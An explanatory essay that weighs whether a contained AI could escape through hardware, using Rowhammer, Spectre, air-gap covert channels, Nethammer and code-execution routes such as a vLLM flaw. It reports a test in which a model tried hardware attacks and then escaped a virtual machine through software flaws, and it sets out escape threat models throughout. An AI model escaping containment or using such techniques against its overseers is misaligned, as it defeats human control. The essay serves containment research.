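# Whether an AI's escape through hardware requires superintelligence or only knowledge of published exploits

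## What is a hardware escape, and what is in dispute?

A contained AI, or boxed AI, is one that its developers run inside technical limits meant to stop it affecting anything outside approved channels. Developers usually do this so they can study a system before they know whether it is safe to connect it to anything. An oracle is a contained AI that may only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe it as a system confined to a single output channel, and they worry mainly that a clever oracle might use that channel to talk its operators into releasing it. A hardware escape instead gets past containment by using physical behaviour of the computer that its logical design ignores, for example by running a calculation whose electrical side effects change data that the program has no permission to modify.

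An AI might interfere with its own computer because doing so helps it achieve its goal, even if it has no wish for freedom. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, imagine a very capable AI whose only goal is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can hold. An AI that cared only about score would have reason to use the same bugs, and then to look for more in the software underneath the game.

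Developers can contain an AI with several layers of protection. A memory-safe programming language stops a program from accessing memory outside its own data. A sandbox in the operating system restricts which files and services the program can use. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that isolates one program's environment from others on the same physical machine. An air gap is the absence of any connection to outside networks. All but the air gap are software, and that software depends on the processor and memory chips behaving as their designers intended.

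### Why a correct program can still fail

The strongest assurance an engineer can give for a software layer is a mathematical proof. A much-cited example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do). Its developers produced a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code meets its specification. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, this proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and behaves as the formal model predicts. It also assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, because it does not cover them. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

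In *BP*, a paper on the caveats of such proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain that a proof concerns a formal model of a system and cannot by itself establish anything about the real machine. The usual model assumes, without stating it, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but the Rowhammer attack changes cells without writing to them. The theorem is still true of the model, but the real machine is open to attack. Their other example concerns the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An engineer could prove, in a model, that a certain two-line program affects only certain parts of the cache, but since researchers published the Spectre attacks in January 2018, nobody should believe the same of a real processor. Murray and van Oorschot add that the models may have to include some other exotic processor feature next year.

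Theorists can repair a model once they know what it lacks. Morales (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, compares what a program leaks on an idealised processor with what it leaks on a processor that guesses ahead, to check whether the guessing adds a leak. Eight years after Spectre, though, Morales still describes existing countermeasures as lacking a formal account of the security they provide. Theorists extend their proofs to physical effects one at a time, as each becomes known, so no model includes an effect that nobody has described.

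### Three families of attack

Rowhammer changes stored bits in memory by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. A program can therefore corrupt another program's memory just by reading its own. In 2015, Seaborn and Dullien published two working attacks based on these errors on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team. One broke out of Native Client, a sandbox that checked a program's instructions before running them and relied on them staying unchanged in memory afterwards. The other gave an ordinary program on a Linux machine access to all of the machine's physical memory. Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, call Rowhammer perhaps the first example of a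 circuit-level failure causing a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

Spectre is a family of attacks that leak data through the traces left by speculative execution, a processor's practice of running likely next instructions before it knows whether the program needs them. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the guess may already have changed the cache, and careful timing reveals the change. Timing is used here as a side channel, an unintended physical signal that reveals data. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) read the entire memory of a test program this way, and read a web browser's memory using only JavaScript, the language of code in web pages. Google engineers Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019) concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* that such leaks defeated all confidentiality enforced by programming languages on the hardware of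 the time. Google's Chrome browser switched to keeping untrusted code in separate processes.

Air-gap signals carry data away from a computer that has no network connection. Software on the machine varies something physical, and a receiver nearby decodes the variation. The signal is therefore a covert channel, a side channel that two cooperating parties use deliberately to communicate. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, likewise distinguishes accidental leaks through a side channel from a covert channel, in which a compromised device encodes information on purpose. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists methods that use radio, magnetic fields, light, vibration, sound and heat. Removing the obvious hardware does not always prevent these signals. *Fansmitter* (2016) describes how a computer without speakers can signal through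 the noise of its cooling fans, and *BitWhisper* (2015) describes two neighbouring computers that signal to each other by heat.

These channels differ greatly in speed. Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) collected published rates in *SPECTER*, which is unrelated to Spectre, and added their own channel based on USB power control. The radio figure below comes from *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), an experiment that used the activity of ordinary memory chips as a transmitter.

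| Signal | Source in the computer | Reported rate | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Processor | 1–8 bits an hour | Heat sensor nearby |
| Changes in USB power or device state | USB port | 0.2–1 bit a second | Connected phone, or someone watching the device |
| Magnetic field | Processor | Up to 5 bits a second | Magnetic sensor in a phone |
| Sound | Internal speaker | Up to 20 bits a second | Microphone |
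| Radio | Memory | Up to 1,000 bits a second | Radio receiver, within 3 metres at that rate |

At 1,000 bits a second, a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about four seconds to send. At eight bits an hour, it takes three weeks. A large AI model's files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and sending just one hundred gigabytes would take about 25 years even by the radio method. A contained AI could plausibly use such a channel to send out a password or a short message, but not a copy of itself.

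The demonstrations in all three families start from code execution, the ability to run instructions of one's choice on a machine. A contained AI does not necessarily have this ability just because it runs on a machine. A system that only returns text may have no direct way to choose what the machine runs.

### Leaking data, gaining privileges and reaching the outside

Hardware attacks have three different outcomes: leaking data, gaining privileges on the machine, and reaching the outside world. But discussions of escape often treat any successful attack as if it let the AI out.

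Leaking data means learning something that the containment was supposed to hide, and it doesn't require changing anything on the machine. Kocher and colleagues write that Spectre lets an attacker violate the secrecy of memory "but not integrity". A stolen password may be useful later, but the AI still needs somewhere to enter it.

Gaining privileges means getting permission to do things that the sandbox, the operating system or the virtual machine had forbidden. Rowhammer can lead to this because it may alter bits in the tables that record which programs may use which memory. Gaining privileges matters for a contained AI even if nothing leaves the room. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) observe in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that an air gap does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. An AI in control of the machine might falsify the results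 that its developers use to decide whether to trust it. It might also hide something in the firmware, the software built into a device, where it could survive into the next test.

Privileges on a machine do not always give an AI a way to communicate with the outside world. They may well do so if the machine has a network connection. But Choi and colleagues consider an attacker with full administrative control of an isolated computer, and point out that this control alone provides no external communication path. The air-gap signals are an attempt to create one, but they need a nearby receiver, either held by someone who knows to listen or on a device that an accomplice has already compromised. This would be hard to arrange for an AI with no prior contact with anyone outside.

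No known espionage has depended on such signals. ESET (2021), a security company, compared the 17 known malicious toolkits built to cross air gaps. All of them moved data on USB drives, and ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission. The attackers were human and could count on somebody to carry a drive across the gap, so this is weak evidence about what an AI could do without that help. It does suggest that covert channels are harder to use in practice than laboratory results imply.

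An AI has fully escaped only when it reaches the outside world. A demonstration that leaks data or gains privileges is evidence about one stage of an escape, and its weight depends on the barriers that remain after that stage.

### Four levels of ability

Writers on containment have often framed the question in terms of general intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the typical claim that keeping a highly intelligent system in its box may be infeasible, though boxing may still be useful for more limited systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume their oracle is arbitrarily superintelligent, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. That assumption is sensible for designing a box, but it doesn't establish how little ability an AI would need to break out of one.

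Babcock and colleagues came closer to an answer in their 2017 guidelines, which matched kinds of ability to kinds of attack. They suggest that an AI good at planning and hacking might escape through security vulnerabilities, and that one also strong in technological research might find surprising side-channel attacks. Because their scheme links side channels to the ability to find them, it has no separate category for an AI that uses a side channel human researchers published years earlier. Distinguishing four levels of ability makes room for that case.

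The lowest level is recalling a published attack. A published exploit is an attack whose method anyone can read, so a model's training data may include it. The Rowhammer and Spectre papers both describe attacks of this kind. At this level an AI can do no more than explain correctly what the attack does and why it works.

Making the attack work on a particular machine is harder, because hardware varies. Kim and colleagues found no errors in 19 of their 129 memory modules. Seaborn and Dullien saw errors on only some of the laptops they tried. Kocher and colleagues report that some of their tests succeeded on one generation of Intel processors and failed on another. An attacker therefore has to learn how the target machine behaves, usually by experiment, and adjust the method.

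The machine's owners may have applied a mitigation, a change to hardware, firmware or software meant to stop a known attack. The attacker may then need a variant, a new attack that uses a known physical effect in a way existing defences miss. Kocher and colleagues expected variants of Spectre from the outset. They sketched several that they had not built, and concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculatively executed code could leak sensitive information. Finding a variant takes invention, but the attacker already has an explanation of the underlying physics.

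At the highest level, an AI discovers a new physical effect, or a design flaw that nobody has described, and builds an attack on it. Defenders have no mitigation to apply because the effect or flaw was unknown. The most extreme speculation that Babcock and colleagues mention relies on this ability. In it, an AI chooses computations that make a processor "trigger unknown corner cases in physics".

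Human researchers have worked at all four levels, so none of them is superhuman by definition. An escape would require superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond human insight, only if human researchers could not have found any of the effects that a contained AI can still exploit. The dispute is over which level an escape needs. If an AI can escape by recalling a published exploit and adapting it to the machine it runs on, hardware escape is a concern for any system with the skills of a competent security engineer. If mitigations have blocked the published attacks and their likely variants, an escape would need a discovery that hardware security researchers have so far missed.

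## What does each side argue?

Since about 2015, mostly in essays and forum threads, people have given three different answers to how capable an AI would have to be to escape through hardware. Some argue that exploiting physics takes insight far beyond any human's. Others argue that the AI needs only what human researchers have already published. A third group argues that the AI's ability matters less than whether the target machine allows the attack at all. Most of the disagreement is over the factual claims about computers or AI that each answer relies on.

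### The argument from superhuman insight

An early version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. His article *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), on the website Arbital, discusses agents whose possible strategies people cannot all hold in their minds. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. Tic-tac-toe looks safer still, because even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only if the agent can't "modulate some transistors to form a wireless radio", get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human player.

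As an argument about how capable an AI has to be, the idea has four steps:

1. A computer is a physical object, and it can behave in ways that its logical design leaves out.
2. To exploit that behaviour, an AI must model its hardware better than the hardware's designers do.
3. Modelling hardware that well takes insight far beyond any human's.
4. So only a superintelligence could escape through hardware.

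Hardly anyone disputes the first step, since Rowhammer is an example of it. The second and third steps are empirical and can be checked against the history of hardware security. If human researchers found exploitable effects by ordinary means, at least some hardware attacks don't need superhuman insight.

Yudkowsky's example needs only the claim that a superintelligence would find such effects, not the second and third steps. It leaves open whether something less capable could find them too. Similarly, Babcock and colleagues observe in their 2017 guidelines that earlier work on containment generally assumed a superintelligent AI, so that "any exploit that seems theoretically possible will be within the AGI's reach". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that performs at a roughly human level or better on most mental tasks.) They thought developers could probably find and fix every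 flaw a human could find, but they saw no reason to expect the result to withstand anything smarter. They also mention speculation that an AI might turn ordinary components into radios, but they were more worried about software, because every major virtual machine and sandbox product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

A bolder claim is that nobody short of a superintelligence could build any fairly complicated system that would be secure against a superintelligent attack. This claim is about defenders, and it could be true even if an average security engineer could also break into the system. It therefore doesn't support the idea that an escape requires superintelligence, although it is easy to confuse "a superintelligence could get out this way" with "only a superintelligence could get out this way".

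### Attacks that cross layers

The claim about defenders rests mainly on an argument about layers of abstraction. Engineers build computers in layers. Circuits carry out instructions, the operating system uses those instructions to run programs, and programs do the work people see. Engineers working on one layer rely on a simplified picture of the layers below it, and they usually check each layer against its own rules. An attack may combine steps in several layers, and each step may look harmless to someone checking only the layer where it happens.

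The usual example is a computer that leaks data through the sound of its hard drive. MacDailyNews' *Hackers can now steal data by listening to the sound of a hard drive* (2016) describes an attack in which malware controls the drive's actuator, the arm that moves across the disks to read and write, and a nearby smartphone picks up the noise. The sound comes from the arm's movements, though people who use the example sometimes describe a change in the drive's spinning speed. Someone reviewing the software would see a program using the disk, as most programs do, and someone inspecting the room would see a phone near a computer. Neither would suspect a communication channel without knowing that disk activity makes noise that can carry data.

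This shows that a defender who thinks about one layer at a time can miss an attack. But human researchers found the hard-drive channel, so finding it can't have required superintelligence. Once they had described it, defenders could counter it, for example by keeping phones out of the room or fitting solid-state drives, which have no moving arm. The argument is more persuasive for cross-layer attacks that nobody has described, and nobody knows how many remain.

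*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, describes how a hacker ignores the objects a system appears to consist of, works out what it is really made of, and uses those parts to change the system at will. A mathematician works in the opposite direction, from messy detail up to a simpler and more abstract description. The essay argues that "abstractions always leak". If so, a proof about an abstraction can never fully secure a real machine, a limit that seL4's developers acknowledge for their own proof.

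The essay also gives a reason to doubt that an attacker must understand the hardware better than its designers do. An attacker who finds a leak in an abstraction may understand most of the machine far less well than the designers, and only has to know one thing that they overlooked or thought unimportant.

Whether a defender fails also depends on more than complexity. A very simple system gives an attacker little to work with, but whether a complicated one is open to attack depends on the code it runs and the inputs an attacker can control. Engineers can also limit the damage when a complicated machine is compromised by placing a simple device between it and a more important machine, and building the device to send only messages in one fixed format. An attacker who took over the complicated machine could then put false information in the messages but couldn't send any other kind. So the bold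 claim about defenders is also partly empirical, because it depends on how much of a system engineers can simplify or isolate while keeping it useful.

### Could an AI work out its hardware by thought alone?

If an AI did need a better model of its hardware than the designers have, it could not feasibly calculate one from the laws of physics. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a chip, but they can't solve it exactly for anything of realistic size. A full description of N electrons, on a grid with K points in each of three dimensions, takes K³ᴺ numbers. With ten grid points in each dimension, describing the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

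A superintelligence would therefore have to approximate, as physicists do, though it might do so much better than they can. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly outperformed earlier methods on a problem whose exact equations are just as impractical to solve. But AlphaFold learned from many shapes that scientists had already measured. An AI studying its own hardware would need measurements too, partly because two chips of the same design differ in their impurities and small manufacturing defects, and theory can't reveal which defects a particular chip has.

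A process with no understanding can find an unexpected physical effect if it has enough opportunity to experiment. In a well-known case, researchers tried to produce a circuit with a regular oscillating signal by using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the ones that score best. It produced a circuit whose transistors worked as a radio. Writers on AI risk cite the case to show how many possibilities the physical world contains, but it is also evidence that using them doesn't take superhuman understanding.

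Developers can try to keep this kind of knowledge from an AI. Babcock and colleagues point out that hardware manuals and cybersecurity books would make it easier for an AI to invent attacks, and that its developers control everything it learns from. They add that an AI able to perform experiments might work out its surroundings without any books. Yudkowsky had speculated that a superintelligence would need very little data to do this, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, had argued that learning about the world requires a great deal of gradual observation.

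The online essay *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes further and argues that developers could shut this knowledge out completely. A program with no clock, no network access and no source of randomness should give the same result on any machine, so it can learn nothing about the particular machine it runs on. Stray memory errors would still reach the program, but the essay argues that random errors contain nothing useful. Critics reply that small rounding errors in arithmetic can reveal how a processor divides up its work, and that an AI might find some physical fault to use as a crude clock. The proposal also does nothing to stop signals going out.

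A more practical difficulty is that the plan also requires training data that reveal nothing about the world developers want to hide. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself meets that condition, but a language model trained on ordinary text does not, because the text describes processors, operating systems and quite possibly the attacks themselves.

### The argument from published attacks

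People were making the argument from published attacks before language models were capable of much. In 2015, shortly after researchers reported causing Rowhammer errors from JavaScript, a joking forum post offered advice to any AI stuck in a provably secure sandbox. Its reading list consisted entirely of work by human researchers. Set out in full, the argument behind the joke is:

1. Human researchers have shown that a program can break out of a sandbox by exploiting physical effects.
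2. They have published their methods, so an AI can learn them.
3. An AI with the skills of a competent security engineer can make a published method work on the machine it runs on.
4. That machine is still open to the method.
5. So such an AI could escape without any superhuman insight.

The first two steps are documented. The third and fourth are empirical questions. The third becomes more plausible each year as AI systems become more skilled, while the fourth should become less plausible as manufacturers add mitigations.

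Babcock and colleagues made a similar argument in *The AGI Containment Problem*. Their main example is an AI about as capable as one of the smartest humans, well short of superintelligence. They warn that a memory-safe programming language would not fully protect against it, because a program can cause an already known hardware fault such as Rowhammer just by performing a computation. They also warn that an AI behind an air gap could use another known effect, adjusting its computation to send radio signals to someone outside.

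Slides from a talk on the same work list a few published attacks, including GSMem, in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that creates radio interference, which a modified mobile phone picks up. But Babcock and colleagues also say in the slides that "Vulns aren't magic", meaning that developers can identify the types of vulnerability in advance and guard against them. Publishing an attack informs defenders as well as attackers, so the argument from published attacks is strongest for machines whose owners have been slow to act on them.

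It also assumes that knowing about an attack is most of the work of carrying it out. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a model trying to escape a virtual machine attempted hardware attacks on a computer whose owner had switched off the mitigations. It found the attacks too unreliable and escaped through software flaws instead. The test involved only one model on one computer, so it can't show that published hardware attacks are generally impractical. But the conditions unusually favoured the attacker, and the result is some evidence against the third step.

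### The argument from the target

The argument from the target holds that the outcome depends on the target's design rather than the attacker's intelligence. It took shape in a 2022 forum discussion about whether people would need superhuman AI to make computers secure against attacks like Rowhammer. An engineer replied that such attacks work only if the target meets a long list of conditions, including running the attacker's code. The target's designers decide whether it meets those conditions, and if it doesn't, even a more intelligent attacker has nothing to exploit.

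Ordinary engineers have already built some machines that fit this description. A controller in a satellite may run a single program from memory that nothing on board can rewrite. It has no web browser and no way to accept new code. Other safety-critical systems have three computers that perform the same calculation and vote on the answer. To defeat the vote, an attacker would have to cause the same error in two computers at the same moment, which is very hard with an attack that changes bits partly at random.

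Proponents of this argument concede that someone will eventually find a way to break any general-purpose computer that runs an attacker's code, so they advise never running such code. This is close to the argument from published attacks. The two sides differ mainly over which machines are relevant, so the important empirical question is whether the computers that run contained AIs are more like satellite controllers or ordinary servers.

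Large AI models run on general-purpose computers that are mostly like ordinary servers, with added graphics processors. An AI that writes and tests software has to run code. Babcock and colleagues predicted that, in practice, developers would do all their AGI experiments on networked computers because they couldn't get their work done otherwise. A developer can remove many of the conditions for a hardware attack, but doing so may make the AI much less useful.

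The condition about running code also has exceptions, at least for leaks. Schneier on Security's *Side Channels Are Common* reports on research showing that the microphones built into ordinary PCs accidentally pick up electromagnetic signals from the computer's own calculations. An internet voice call can carry these signals to a distant listener, who doesn't need to run any code on the computer. However, this does little to help a contained AI escape, because an AI that received such a recording might learn a secret from someone else's computer but would still be inside its own.

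A more general weakness is that the list of conditions comes from known attacks. An attack based on an effect nobody has described would have its own conditions, and a designer can't deliberately remove a condition without knowing about it. Some precautions, such as refusing to run outside code, also protect against many unknown attacks, while others, such as correcting memory errors, protect only against particular kinds of fault. Machines that must run the AI's code can't refuse it, so an undiscovered effect could still be used against them.

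People have since used the argument to defend the containment of early advanced AI systems. They accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be extremely dangerous in the long run, but argue that developers have more time to study an AI that can't easily leave the laboratory's computers. Some have admitted that they are trusting the original engineer's expertise. That is a weak basis for such a technical claim, but anyone can check the conditions against the published experiments.

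### Do researchers and journalists overstate the danger?

Sceptics about hardware attacks also question the evidence. They argue that researchers win publications and rewards for showing that an attack works, but little for showing that one fails. Journalists have no story if nothing breaks, so nobody reports on the many computers that an attack would have left unharmed. In this view, some attacks exist mainly to lengthen researchers' publication lists, and the public comes to believe that computer security is much worse than it is.

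News coverage gives the sceptics some support. The MacDailyNews headline says that hackers "can now steal data" by listening to a hard drive. Only the text mentions two severe restrictions: the computer must already contain the right malware, and a nearby device must be set up to detect the signal.

The researchers who first described Rowhammer and Spectre were careful to report their failures along with their successes, and a reader of their work would not conclude that every computer is vulnerable. The bias toward successful attacks probably comes less from their papers than from which projects researchers choose to finish and publish, and from how journalists cover them.

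Even a strong bias of this kind can only mislead people about how many machines an attack works on or how much effort it takes. Seaborn and Dullien did get a program out of a sandbox in 2015, whatever their reasons for publishing. Their demonstration proves that the attack was possible on the hardware and software they used. The sceptics can still reasonably doubt whether it would work on a different machine several years later.

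The lack of real attacks is better evidence for the sceptics. In the 2022 discussion, eight years after researchers described Rowhammer, the engineer could point to dozens of laboratory reproductions but no known use by a criminal or spy. This agrees with ESET's finding that real attackers crossed air gaps with USB drives. This evidence suggests that hardware attacks are usually a poor choice for human attackers, who can trick someone into installing malware or leave an infected drive for an employee to find.

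The public record is weaker evidence that the attacks can't work. An attack that only leaks data may change nothing on the machine, so the victim might never notice. Intelligence agencies that find a useful attack have good reason to keep it secret, so the record may omit attacks that work. A contained AI may also have fewer alternatives than a human attacker, and so more reason to persist with a difficult method. But if it has an easier route through software, as the model did in the Trail of Bits test, it has the same reason as a human not to attack the hardware.

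### Different answers for different machines

The argument that escape requires superhuman insight and the argument that published attacks are enough can both be right, because they can be about different targets. If an AI runs its own code on an old server with vulnerable memory and no mitigations, a published attack may be enough, provided the AI can make it work reliably. If the machine's designers have dealt with every known hardware effect and all the variants they could think of, the AI would need to discover something new. Whether this takes superhuman insight depends on how hard the remaining effects are to find.

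Published research can also reduce the ability needed to exploit the same machine, from making an original discovery to adapting someone else's. Kim and colleagues found vulnerable memory modules from 2012 and 2013. In 2013, an AI running on a computer with those modules would have had to discover the effect itself, because no one had publicly shown how to use it in an attack. By the end of 2015, it could have read descriptions of the effect and of two working attacks.

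## Can a model attack hardware if it cannot run code?

On present evidence, a model that can't run code can't attack hardware. No published experiment shows a language model attacking the hardware it runs on through its text alone, and it is hard to see how one could, given how such models work. But text can end up being run as code in several ordinary ways, and many developers now give their models tools that run code.

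### What a model controls when it only writes text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, software on the server uses the text so far and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The engineers who wrote the software that runs the model chose which instructions the processor carries out. That software and the operating system determine where in memory the weights go. The model's text changes the numbers in the calculation but has almost no influence on the instructions or the addresses. If a model writes out a complete Rowhammer program, the server stores it as text, and memory is at no more risk than before unless something runs the program.

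Known hardware attacks need much more control over the computer than a model has if it cannot run code. Memory cells gradually lose their charge, so the computer refreshes each row, typically every 64 milliseconds. A Rowhammer attacker has to access the rows next to the target thousands of times between refreshes. The attacker also has to keep forcing the data out of the cache so that each read reaches the memory chips.

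Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre attacks that rely on precise timing, but a model that only writes text has no clock. It could perhaps send a very slow signal across an air gap by alternating long and short answers, but it would still need a receiver nearby.

### How text becomes code

The 2020 forum post *How GPT-N will escape from its AI-box*, published when GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model, describes an early scenario. A user types a question into a web page, and a future model, GPT-N, replies with text that contains JavaScript. Because of a flaw in the browser, the JavaScript runs instead of being displayed as text. GPT-N can therefore run a program of its choice on the user's computer, and the user may not notice.

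One commenter objected that GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next word of human writing, and people rarely answer a question by attacking the questioner's browser. Most online replies to really hard questions are wrong or evasive, and GPT-N would imitate them. Even a prompt that looked like the start of a paper by leading experts might fail, because the model could predict that such experts wouldn't publish a dangerous exploit. This objection was reasonable for GPT-3 but is weaker for current models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. A model trained that way may write a working exploit if it helps with the task.

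An objection from web security has held up better. Human attackers have long hidden code in text that websites display, a technique called cross-site scripting, and web developers have easy, well-tested defences against it. The page only has to display the model's reply as text and never run it as code. A critic replied that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and that an AI that knows every past attack might find a way through. That is possible, but the model would get few attempts, because it could try something only when a user sent a question, and it wouldn't normally find out whether the attempt had worked.

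Even if the scenario is realistic, it has little to do with hardware. The code would run in the browser on the user's computer rather than on the server, so a software flaw would already have let it out of the box. A hardware attack could only come later, to gain more privileges on the user's machine. Another commenter noted that the model itself would still be on the server. The program would have to communicate with the model through the same interface everyone else uses.

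The commenter who raised web security thought an AI was more likely to exploit a memory error in the software it runs on, because it could experiment with that software constantly. A text-only model could experiment only by writing unusual text that the program processing it might mishandle. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes an error of this kind in vLLM, a program for running language models. Any logged-in user could run code on the server by getting the model to include that code in a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141*, a notice about the same flaw, this was possible because vLLM, when reading the request, passed some of the model's output to a Python function that runs text as code.

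The vLLM developers have fixed the flaw. In the attack GitLab describes, a human supplies the code and the model only repeats it, but a model could have written the code itself. This case is more relevant to hardware escape than the browser scenario, because the code would run on the model developer's own servers.

A person can also run code that the model wrote, as programmers do all the time, and each program they run gives the model one chance at code execution. A careful reviewer might notice a program that keeps reading the same few places in memory for no apparent reason, but few people check every line of a long program. The model also relies on the person running the program to report the results, which is a serious handicap because a hardware attack usually needs repeated adjustment to the particular machine.

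A tool that runs code removes this handicap by sending the results straight back to the model. A developer who calls a model "text-only" may mean only that it doesn't handle images or sound. Cloudflare (2025) uses the term for two OpenAI models on its service, but also says that OpenAI trained them specifically to run Python.

### Can a programming language protect the hardware?

A developer who lets a model run code can still restrict the language it uses. A JavaScript program can't choose memory addresses or processor instructions, because the browser makes those decisions when it translates the program. One commenter on the joking 2015 post that offered advice to sandboxed AIs argued that such restrictions would stop Rowhammer. The attacks the commenter knew about used a special instruction to empty the cache, and a program couldn't issue it without bypassing the compiler.

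Another reader replied that researchers had just caused Rowhammer errors without the special instruction. *Rowhammer.js* (Gruss, Maurice and Mangard, 2015) describes how they did this with JavaScript in the Firefox browser. Their program read other data in an order that pushed the target data out of the cache. On one test machine, this removed the target data 99.99% of the time, compared with 95.2% for an earlier method. Firefox translated the JavaScript into machine code efficient enough to make the reads fast enough to cause errors. The error rate was negligibly different from that of a version in ordinary machine code that emptied the cache in the same way.

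Gruss and colleagues tested three computers and expected a remote attack to succeed on only one of them, a laptop, as normally configured. Another, a desktop, produced no repeatable errors, even with the special instruction, until the team weakened its default memory settings.

The reader also complained, only partly correctly, that the team had modified the JavaScript interpreter to reveal physical addresses, which would have been a substantial cheat. In an initial test, a separate tool watched Firefox's memory and supplied the addresses. But the final version described in the 2015 draft inferred enough about the addresses from the way Firefox stored large blocks of data.

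The draft demonstrated errors but not a full takeover of the machine. A later version of the paper describes a proof of concept that could gain access to all physical memory on Linux computers running Firefox, but it didn't work in Chrome. Finding a usable error could take several hours, and the victim had to stay on the web page the whole time, which the team admitted was unrealistic for an attack on the public. A contained AI with a long-running job of its own would not need a visitor to stay on a page.

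The sceptical reader concluded that code in such a sandbox is at a large disadvantage, but that defenders should not assume they are safe. This seems about right. *Rowhammer.js* was followed by SMASH, a 2021 attack that also runs in JavaScript and is cited in *SoK* (2022), a review of Rowhammer research. Gruss and colleagues expected their method to work in any language that lets a program read memory quickly enough in the right pattern. A restricted language can therefore make Rowhammer harder by slowing or rearranging those reads, but the rule against naming addresses is not enough by itself to prevent the attack.

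### Attacks that run no code on the target

An attacker doesn't always have to access the vulnerable rows directly. *Exploring the Horizon* (Naseredini, 2023), a survey of Rowhammer, describes "implicit" attacks, in which the attacker's program gets another part of the system to access the rows. Unlike Nethammer, these attacks still begin with a program on the target machine.

In *Nethammer*, Lipp, Gruss and colleagues (2018) caused memory errors in a computer by flooding it with network messages. The computer's own software read certain memory locations to handle each message. With enough messages, those reads became frequent enough to cause Rowhammer errors, in which repeated access to one part of memory changes data stored nearby. The team writes that researchers had until then widely assumed a machine was safe from Rowhammer if an attacker couldn't run code on it.

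The results depended heavily on the target:

| Target | Condition | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Non-standard network driver that empties the cache | About one every 350 milliseconds |
| Server | Network code restricted to a small share of the cache | 45 an hour |
| Phone | Connection slower than 16 megabits a second | None in 12 hours |

Lipp and colleagues could not choose which bits changed. Some errors froze the machine at once, one left it unable to restart, and another stopped all users from logging in. The team also outlined ways to exploit random errors. For example, an attacker could get a server to load so many users' public keys that an error would probably damage one of them, which might let the attacker impersonate its owner. But this only works on a server that holds suitable data and answers many requests. A contained AI that needed one particular change to its own permissions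 would be more likely to crash the computer than to get that change.

Nethammer shows that a hardware attack does not always need code execution on the target. The attacker must make the target access memory very quickly and in a suitable pattern, usually by running code on it. Sending text is far too slow. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces roughly 3,200 bits a second. Lipp and colleagues used up to 500 megabits a second in their desktop attack, more than 150,000 times as much.

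### Could a model use its own computation?

Computing each token takes an enormous number of memory reads, even though the model may produce text slowly. If a text-only model could hammer memory at all, it would probably have to do so through this computation.

A model would have difficulty causing Rowhammer by generating text, because its reads are spread across all its weights. A model that writes 100 tokens a second goes through its weights about once every 10 milliseconds, so it reads each weight about six times between memory refreshes. Rowhammer needs thousands of accesses to the same rows in that time. This is a rough estimate. The software uses some smaller pieces of data much more often, but the processor tends to keep those in its cache, where reading them again doesn't disturb the memory chips.

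In some models, the text slightly influences which memory the computer reads. The two OpenAI models that Cloudflare describes are mixtures of experts, which divide many of their weights into groups and use only the relevant groups for each query. Such a model might make the computer use one group more often by writing about a certain subject, but the computer would still read that group only about once per token, so the gap would remain.

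*BitHydra* (2025), a paper on using Rowhammer to tamper with language models, notes that researchers have caused errors in the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. In the attacks it cites, the errors were caused by malicious code rather than by a model's ordinary calculations.

There is some evidence that models can influence their own activations, the intermediate numbers in their calculations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activations represented the word, but less strongly when the researchers told the model not to think about it. Every model tested showed this basic effect.

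Much of a model's influence on its activations may come from its choice of words, because each word it writes becomes an input to the next step. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) tested this by replacing the model's sentences with randomly chosen ones. The model could still shift its activations in the requested direction, but by much less. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), which found limited control, addresses the same problem by having a different model write the sentences. If the other model's sentences can move the activations just as far, the result is not evidence that the first model has special access to them.

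The broadest test, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), covered 25 models. Most could start and stop representing a concept and adjust its strength. Their timing was inexact, and they couldn't direct the effect to a particular layer (one stage of the calculation).

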